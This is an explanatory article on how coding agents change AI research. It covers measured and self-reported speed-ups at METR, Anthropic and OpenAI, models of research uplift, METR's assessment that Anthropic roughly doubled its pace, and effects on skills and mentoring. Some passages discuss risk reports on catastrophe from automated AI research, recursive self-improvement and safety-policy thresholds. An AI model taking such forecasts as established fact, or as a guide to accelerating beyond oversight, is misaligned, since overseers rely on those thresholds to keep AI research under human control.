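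OpenAI says that it has since moved safety work deeper into the development of its models and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company's leadership made this decision after a serious incident, and researchers would have had to follow it however much work the coding took. Coding agents may have made the decision easier to carry out, because they can write many of the tests that safety work requires.

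Computing use is an incomplete measure of changes in what researchers study, since a researcher can spend a month designing a safety test that runs in an hour. Working time is a better measure, and OpenAI's November report included how its researchers divide theirs. But time can also mislead. If agents halve the hours that a training project takes, safety work will take up a larger share of working time even if nobody spends an extra hour on it.

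Neither OpenAI's data nor the surveys isolate how easier coding affects what researchers choose to study, because models, computing power and company policy all changed in the same months. A laboratory could learn more by giving a new agent to half of its teams, chosen at random, three months before the others. If both halves had the same number of chips, the laboratory could compare how many new questions each half proposed, how much computing power the proposals needed, and how many relied on an existing score.

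### More work of little value

Easier coding should lower the average value of what researchers produce, even if they choose sensibly what to test. In the threshold example, agents make it worthwhile to test ideas with as little as a 1.6% chance of success. Suppose a group has 100 small ideas, with chances of success spread evenly from zero to 10%.

| | Coding by hand | Coding with an agent | Difference |
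|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas worth testing | 50 | 84 | 34 |
| Expected successes | 3.75 | 4.87 | 1.12 |
| Average success rate | 7.5% | 5.8% | 3.3% for the additional ideas |

The group runs 68% more experiments but has only 30% more successes. The extra experiments are still worth running, since each costs $800 and brings in $1,650 on average. But anyone who measured progress by the number of experiments would overestimate it, and the lower success rate would make the group look worse at choosing ideas than before.

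Anthropic classified 8.6% of its staff's Claude Code tasks in August 2025 as fixes for "papercuts", minor annoyances that people usually put off fixing. These fixes ranged from terminal shortcuts to tools for visualising performance. Anthropic suggests that many small fixes could add up to a larger gain in efficiency.

Researchers can easily overestimate the value of what they build with an agent. Suppose a dashboard takes twenty minutes to build with an agent and saves an hour of work over its lifetime. Nobody had built it before because it would have taken eight hours by hand. The real gain is forty minutes, but the researcher may feel that the agent saved nearly eight hours. METR's survey gives some support for this. In an early look at work that respondents had made public, METR found signs that the highest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of people's work were too high.

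People disagree about how common such work is. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that engineers' productivity would probably rise much less than tenfold even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value. This surprised one reader, since developers at good organisations are responsible for the quality of what they submit. Both could be right, because a reviewer can confirm that a dashboard is well written without asking whether anyone needs it, and most experimental code never reaches a reviewer.

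Additional experiments can also do harm by producing false findings. If 5% of the ideas that don't work appear to succeed by chance, the group can expect about 2.3 false successes and 3.75 real ones when it codes by hand, and about 4 false and 4.9 real with agents. Among the 34 additional ideas, false successes outnumber real ones by about 1.6 to 1.1.

The group can check for false successes cheaply. It has only about nine apparent successes to retest, and because the code already exists, each retest costs only $500 of computing. If chance alone caused the false successes, retesting would remove all but about one in twenty of them. It would not remove those caused by a mistake in the code or by leaked test data, because the same fault would affect the second test.

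## How much faster have research groups become?

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. Its employees thought AI made them about twelve times faster at their own work, and its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. All three figures could be roughly right, because faster coding doesn't speed up everything a researcher does, and researchers still have to wait for chips.

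### Four kinds of speed-up

Suppose the researcher in the learning-rate project needs two hours to write and test the new schedule by hand, but only 20 minutes with an agent. The researcher is six times faster at that task. The project also includes three hours of reading, planning and interpreting results, which the agent does not shorten. The researcher's total time falls from five hours to three hours and 20 minutes, so researcher uplift on the project is 1.5. If the next step is a two-day run on scarce chips, the laboratory's pace of progress rises by a factor of less than 1.5.

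Code output can grow by more or less than any of these. A researcher who still codes for two hours will produce six times as much code, while one who spends the saved time reading papers will produce the same amount as before.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on one task | Time similar tasks with and without AI | People avoid tasks they would have to do by hand |
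| Code output | Count merged lines per person | AI code may be longer or less useful |
| Researcher uplift | Compare what one person achieves with and without AI | Nobody sees what the person would have achieved without AI |
| Pace of progress | Track how fast an organisation's models improve | Chips and hiring also affect it |

Even one person's speed-up depends on which tasks the comparison uses. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests, with each document or pull request taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request and the engineer still splits the day evenly, the engineer finishes four documents and eight pull requests instead of four of each. The original eight tasks now take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of about 1.33 times, while the new twelve take eight hours instead of twelve, a speed-up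 of 1.5 times.

The tasks that filled the engineer's eight-hour day before AI would now take six hours, so the engineer is 33% faster at them. The tasks that fill the day now would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the engineer is 50% faster at those. Under the formula in METR's example, the gain in value is 41%, which is between the two speedups.

The three numbers differ more when AI saves more time. In a second example, where a pull request that used to take five hours takes one, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. An employee who looks back on a week of work with an agent and estimates how long it would have taken by hand is estimating the gain on new tasks, which is the highest of the three. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that people take on only because AI lets them do it quickly.

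### METR's randomised trials

METR's first trial used data from February to June 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a leading model. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown probably no longer applies, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

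In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include slowdowns of up to 9%, so the trial did not establish that AI helped.

METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

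Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI shortens seven of them by 5% and the other three by 80%, which saves 27.5% of the time overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it balances only the tasks that enter the trial.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with working by hand. Some left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who used agents found it hard to report how long a task took, because they often worked on something else while they waited for the agent.

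METR thinks the trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. One possible remedy is to assign people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but the people who rely on AI most would be even less likely to sign up.

### Estimates from transcripts and code

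METR (2026) also tried to measure speed without asking anyone to give up AI. It analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by hand. METR then divided that estimate by the time the person had spent with the tool, counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message.

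By this measure, Claude Code made the seven people between about 1.5 and 13 times faster at the tasks they used it for. The person with the largest speedup kept more than two main agents running on average, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. Running more agents may have saved that person time, but it may also have made it easier to take on less valuable work.

METR treats the results as a soft upper bound on the real gain. On METR's 34 test cases, the model usually estimated longer times than people did. In one staff member's sample of eight pull requests, work the person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast overall.

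Several METR staff also estimated their own gains for a few days, and every estimate was lower than the model's. They know well that people in the first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and this may have made them more cautious.

Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an engineer without AI. Epoch AI then added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of these working days, up from 2% a year earlier.

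The 2% is only two days out of 101, and the share was about 1% in the second half of 2025, so the recent growth is steeper than the yearly comparison suggests. Still, 75% of days in the latest quarter contained less than 12 hours' worth of work. The estimates are also rough. For the median pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI considers them an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

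### What employees report

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its employees how much AI helps them, and the answers have risen quickly.

| When | Who answered | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 50% more productive |
| March 2026 | About 130 people in a Slack poll | About 4 times the output |
| October 2026 | Staff in informal Slack polls | About 12 times faster |

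Anthropic also published smaller surveys in its system cards. METR notes that those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, quoted a summary of one system card in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of over 3x.

The rise from 1.5 to 12 partly reflects changes in the questions and in who answered them. Being more productive, producing more and working faster are different things. A few enthusiasts can also raise an average a lot. If eight people in ten answer 3 and the other two answer 48, the average is 12. According to Brinsa, employees voted in the October polls with emoji reactions. Colleagues can usually see these, so early votes may have influenced later ones. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

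Survey results differ greatly depending on whether the questions ask about speed or value. METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, about each separately between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while three questions about value gave median gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. One of these asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

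Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to this survey, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. METR also got noticeably different answers to different questions about value, even when it had expected the answers to match. METR suggests that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, since they may be less biased than the employees.

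In May 2026, METR criticised a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If the survey had fewer than 20 respondents, as the one in the Opus 4.6 system card did, that error would change the result by more than five percentage points.

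According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared some of the non-public evidence with the reviewers. The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. Anthropic had used the survey to argue that AI was not yet transforming research, so unreliable surveys can mislead readers about risk as well as inflate claims of productivity.

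In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research raises similar questions about the March poll, such as what Anthropic asked and how long people spent answering. Redwood also asks Anthropic to say openly if the company does not consider such surveys meaningful.

### What eight times the code could mean

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to calculate researcher uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. The calculation begins with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

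research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes it was half, which makes research output the square root of the product of code and other work. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because extra code is less useful without more planning, interpretation and discussion.

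The formula also assumes that code can partly replace other work. For example, instead of thinking hard about which of five methods is best, a researcher can write code to try all five. Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula in which this substitution can be easier or harder.

| How easily code replaces other work | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Researcher uplift |
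|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| As in the basic formula | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Very easily | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

In the first row, researchers finish their coding so quickly that they have far more time for everything else. In the last row, they gain less per hour of coding but spend nearly the whole day coding. These two effects almost cancel out, so the uplift is nearly the same in both rows.

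The result depends much more on the share of the job that was coding. The basic formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding was 30% of the job and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa assumes half for simplicity and says a more thorough analysis should vary the share.

The calculation also treats a line of AI code as equal to a line of human code. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (plausible range 1.22 to 2.57). If AI code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as wordy, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold, and the uplift is √4.4, or about 2.1. Kwa also modeled AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. Combined with the adjustment for wordiness, this gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

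Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones. Kwa therefore puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5. The calculation assumes that AI does not help with other work. A 30% gain in that work would raise the basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

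Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree with Kwa, gives more weight to the wordiness of AI code and to code of very little value. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is nearly useless, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to 8. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single measure and questions which employees the figure covers.

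Kwa's formula also depends on researchers dividing their time in the way that most advances research. If they write extra code because working with agents is fun, code output will rise without a matching gain in research. Kwa finds it plausible that this happens and that some of the code is wordy or barely useful, but thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

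When researchers achieve 2.8 times as much, models improve less than 2.8 times as fast, because research also requires computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. The table applies this formula to several estimates of researcher uplift, holding computing power constant.

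| Researcher uplift | Resulting pace of research |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (Kwa's basic formula, adjusted for wordiness) | 1.5 times |
| 2.8 (Kwa's basic formula) | 1.8 times |
| 3.5 | 2 times |
| 12 (Anthropic's October polls) | 3.9 times |

In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Kwa points out that the uplift could still be above 2, because an organisation's pace also depends on its chips. But if the October polls were accurate, Anthropic's pace under this formula would be nearly four times the old rate. METR's estimate for the same month was about half that.

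### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR estimated Anthropic's pace from the company's own records. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. They report that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to models and free tokens.

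Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves, and Anthropic did not offer.

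The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

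The interval accounts for errors in the models' scores but not for the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison.

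The scores of the newer unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change, because they do not fit the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue for that view from the public models alone. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

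METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October. At that share, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate if the overall pace doubled, 1.24 times if it rose to 1.3 times the old rate, and 2.6 times if it tripled. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

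Readers have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted material. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. According to METR, much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

METR disclosed some possible influences on its judgment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

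Anthropic's estimates had been close to METR's for some time. Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

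The difference between just under 2 and just over 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling of progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

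### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubled pace and estimates a researcher uplift of about 10, far above the 3.5 that Greenblatt's formula gives. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to account for half of the progress. If progress doubles while computing power for training grows at its old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times, since both the total acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

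Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so if computing power grows only as before, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. Finding improvements two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first, so fewer of those remain after several months of faster progress.

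Much of the gap between 3.5 and 10 arises because the two estimates consider the doubling of different things. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula to estimate the uplift needed to double the pace of research at a given moment. Cotra estimates the uplift needed to double the improvement in models, part of which comes from larger training runs that AI has not sped up. Cotra also accounts for new discoveries becoming harder to make, and calls the result very uncertain.

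Cotra notes that an uplift of ten is close to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls. The match only weakly supports either number, because the polls were informal and the calculated uplift shifts by several points under different assumptions. Cotra compares an uplift of ten to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. That is a larger gain than giving each researcher ten assistants, because the assistants would need coordination.

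### Faster progress under human direction

Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while people still directed most of the research, and AI mainly helped them rather than working alone. A laboratory can therefore speed up a great deal without agents that have excellent research judgment. It may be enough for agents to write code, monitor runs and find faults, and for researchers to run experiments they used to skip.

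METR did not publish separate estimates for each stage of training, so it is unclear which of these tasks helped most. Its assessment also does not show whether human direction sped up or slowed down progress. People may have prevented serious mistakes, or agents may have spent hours waiting for people to answer. The doubling applies to tasks with clear results, and Anthropic could be improving its models more slowly at open-ended work. Other laboratories may have gained more or less, depending on their chips, staff and tools.

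Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered the time people spend directing agents.

The time a researcher spends directing agents and checking their work limits researcher uplift, no matter how fast the agents become. If a project used to take a researcher 40 hours, a twelvefold uplift leaves three hours and 20 minutes for choosing the question, writing instructions, checking the results and deciding what to do next. If those steps take eight hours, the uplift cannot exceed fivefold, even if agents do everything else instantly. To raise that limit, the researcher would have to check less, find quicker ways to check, or let agents make some of the decisions.

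## What happens to researchers' skills and to the training of newcomers?

Researchers need skill to direct and check coding agents, and they used to build much of it by doing the work that agents now do. Experienced researchers may lose some of this skill through lack of practice, and newcomers may never acquire it. In two randomised experiments, programmers with AI help learned less about a new tool or understood less of their own code than those without it. Both experiments tested programming rather than research, and the results seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI.

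### Skills that come from doing the work

In the learning-rate project described earlier, the researcher doubted the agent's first result because changing only the seed affected the results almost as much as switching schedules did. People often learn this kind of doubt by getting excited about a gain and watching it vanish when they repeat the run. A newcomer whose agent reruns everything before reporting may have few such disappointments to learn from.

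The agent in that project also found that the script measured progress in training steps instead of elapsed time. A person writing the schedule by hand would have had to find this out too, and would have remembered it in later experiments with the same script. One engineer interviewed by Anthropic described losing this sort of incidental learning. Someone who debugs a hard problem alone learns how the whole system works by reading a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the solution, whereas Claude goes straight to the problem. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks AI how to use it, and can no longer answer teammates' questions from memory.

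Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. One employee worried more about becoming unable to use AI safely than about becoming unable to code alone. People could lose research skills in the same way. When GPT-6 Astra mistook unfinished answers for a finding in Epoch AI's pilot experiment, the people most likely to notice were those who had once set a token budget too low themselves.

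### What Anthropic's staff gained and lost

Many of the same interviewees said Claude had widened the range of work they could do. One engineer who normally worked on servers and databases surprised the company's designers by building a complex user interface, repeatedly asking Claude for changes. Another said that a process of building, scheduling meetings and revising that used to take a couple of weeks could now take a couple of hours with colleagues in the room.

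Some also felt they learned faster because they could try more ideas. One person said that the rate at which they could learn things, "or even just be effective without fully learning things", had completely changed. Working without fully learning is useful for a chart needed only once, but riskier for an analysis that the researcher will have to defend.

Employees disagreed about whether losing coding skills matters. One was "for sure atrophying" as a software engineer but no longer needed the lost skills and thought they could come back. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts. A third objected to the idea of getting rusty because it makes sense only if people will one day go back to coding without AI.

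Several people compared agents to higher-level programming languages, which spare programmers from managing a computer's memory by hand. One engineer pointed out that most programmers no longer understand memory well but still write good software. But unlike a programming language, which follows fixed rules, an agent can misunderstand a request, so its users have more reason to understand what it produces.

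A senior engineer felt fairly safe because they had learned to program "the hard way" and mostly used AI when they already knew the right answer. They thought someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep improving instead of accepting whatever the model wrote. Some employees made that effort by occasionally doing a task themselves even when they knew Claude could do it.

All of this is self-reported, and Anthropic did not test anyone's skills. Claude Code was also only about six months old at the time, so hardly anyone interviewed could have learned to program with it. Their accounts therefore describe no longer practising a skill, rather than never having learned it.

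They were unsure about their own careers, which makes it harder to decide what newcomers should learn. Some planned to specialise more because they expected reviewing AI's work to require deeper knowledge. Others expected to spend more time reaching agreement with colleagues while AI did the implementation. One felt they were coming to work every day to put themselves out of a job. Another feared for junior developers but noted that these developers may be the keenest to adopt new technology, and expected better safeguards and teaching materials to help them.

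### Questions that no longer reach colleagues

By August 2025, many people at Anthropic took their questions to Claude first. One employee asked far more questions than before but sent 80–90% of them to Claude, so colleagues got fewer unless the total had grown at least five- to tenfold. Another employee relied on the team 80% less but called the remaining 20% "crucial". About half of the interviewees said their teams worked together as before.

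A senior engineer found it sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

OpenAI reported similar signs a year later, when attendance at several teams' office hours fell and researchers posted less in a main technical-support channel. The company counted only posts that started a new discussion, so shorter discussions alone would not explain the decline. One team stopped its office hours to spend the time improving its systems.

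Researchers gain a lot if agents answer office-hours questions well. Someone whose run fails at midnight doesn't have to wait for the next session, and the experts can fix the cause of a common problem instead of explaining it every week. But office hours can also teach things that nobody asked about. A newcomer who brings a crashed run may learn that another team has already tried the experiment, and the expert may find out which part of the system confuses people. Others can also read an answer posted in a shared channel, while an agent's answer usually reaches only the person who asked.

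OpenAI's counts don't measure what anyone learned, so they cannot show which effect is larger. They cover contact between researchers and support teams, so mentoring within a research team could have continued unchanged. More reliable infrastructure would also reduce the number of questions.

In interviews for *From Junior to Senior* (2026), junior software engineers described using AI as a first mentor for basic questions that required little background, and senior engineers considered it a good fallback when no person was available. One junior engineer recalled that a mentor had ended their mentoring by suggesting ChatGPT for any further questions. The senior engineers had all mentored others through code review, conversations about design, or debugging. As agents take over more debugging and review, people will have fewer chances to teach this way unless they create new ones.

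### An experiment with an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. All of them had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on understanding Trio's concepts, reading code that used it and finding bugs.

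According to Anthropic's summary, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, a skill people need to check an agent's code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

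Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The median participant hit three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to grasp its main ideas to fix them.

Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
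|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

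The twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the twelve in the first three rows averaged 33%. However, the groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers. The experiment is good evidence that access to AI reduced learning on average, but weaker evidence that asking for explanations prevents the loss.

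Typing out the AI's code by hand did not lead to noticeably higher scores than pasting it, so simply slowing people down may not help. Banning AI may not work either. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. A research group that asks newcomers to do their first project without AI could find that some of them use it too.

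### From one hour of coding to years of research

Researchers often have to learn a new library, so the experiment resembles one part of their work. But it lasted about an hour, and the participants did not need to use Trio afterwards. They were new to the library, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less participation from the user.

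In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew that a test of their understanding would follow.

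Students with the agent built better games in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot's help. Those who had used the agent did little better than the others, even though they started from more accurate code. Beginners with the agent produced first versions as accurate as those of more skilled students, but understood them less. An adviser who sees only a working program therefore can't tell whether the student understands it.

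Students tended to understand less when they pasted in the task description as a prompt or accepted edits automatically, and more when the agent wrote simpler code. A research group could tell its agents to prefer simple code, which would also make the code easier to review.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming-contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice linked to AI use was associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those connected with two elite contests, the ICPC for university students and the IOI for school pupils. The elite contestants may have used AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. But users chose for themselves whether to use AI, and those who were already improving slowly may have turned to it for help.

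None of these studies tested research judgment, which is harder to measure than knowledge of a library because it may take months to find out whether a research question was a good choice. Companies' usage data don't show how that judgment develops either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data mostly show people using skills they already have. For example, the data show that experts get more work out of agents per instruction, but not whether today's beginners are becoming experts. The paper also cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

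### Learning by directing and reviewing

Some scientists think students can learn what they need without writing most of the code. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), particle physicists argue that programming has taken over graduate training in their field and distracts students from physics. If agents wrote the code, students could spend more time learning to ask good questions and to judge whether an analysis is trustworthy. They would still have to understand the code and validate the agents' work.

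This argument applies less well to machine learning, where code is often the thing under study. The new learning-rate schedule was only a few lines long, but misunderstanding how the script measured time would have changed what the experiment tested. Machine-learning students also spend many hours converting data and restarting failed jobs, though, and they could probably hand much of that work to agents with little loss.

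Agents could help students develop research judgment faster. A student who can run thirty experiments a year instead of ten has more chances to predict a result and find out why the prediction was wrong. But the student has to make the prediction before seeing the agent's summary, and investigate surprises instead of asking the agent to explain them.

Newcomers who cannot yet review code have difficulty learning by reviewing what an agent writes. In a survey for *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 61% of 33 students believed they could write instructions that led an agent to the result they wanted, but only 36% believed they could judge whether its code was correct. Most were close to graduating, and 70% had already been using AI for programming at least daily. The first two figures measure confidence, and the students who felt sure of their judgment may not have been the best reviewers.

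In *Expertise before augmentation*, a guide to using AI during research training, Krishnan (2026) recommends that doctoral students build expertise in a task before they use AI for it. In machine learning, a student might write and debug one small training script by hand, then direct an agent on the next. Krishnan works at a medical campus and offers practical advice, but does not test whether the order matters.

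Mathematicians have also considered which decisions students should make themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), a group of geometers accept AI as a tool but insist that mathematicians must decide which questions are important and whether a result is interesting. They acknowledge that their guidelines may soon be obsolete.

Supervisors may also need teaching. *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes mentoring in both directions, because trainees often know AI tools better than their mentors do, while mentors have the subject expertise. This would not suit every group. Dettmers, for example, builds many of the tools that his students use.

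*Harnessing Hype to Teach Empirical Thinking* (2026) describes a university seminar that used coding assistants to teach students how to design studies. Half of the students wrote a program with GitHub Copilot and half without it, and then they swapped for a second program. Afterwards they analysed the results with their instructors. Without the swap, one group might have done better just because it had stronger programmers, a problem that also arises when researchers compare two models. Each of the 13 students received individual feedback on study design and presentation from one of nine doctoral or postdoctoral researchers.

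Few research groups can give newcomers that much attention, but agents may free up some of the time needed. An expert who no longer spends an afternoon a week on routine troubleshooting could use part of that time to go through an agent's analysis with a newcomer. The mathematics-forum experiment described earlier would make a good exercise. The newcomer would get the agent's report of a jump from 40% to 58%, along with the data and raw outputs, and have to decide whether to believe the report.

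None of these studies covers junior hiring in machine-learning groups. Agents could reduce it by doing the small, well-defined tasks that groups used to give to beginners, or increase it by making beginners useful sooner. A group that hires fewer beginners will have less training to do now, but fewer experienced people to check its agents later.
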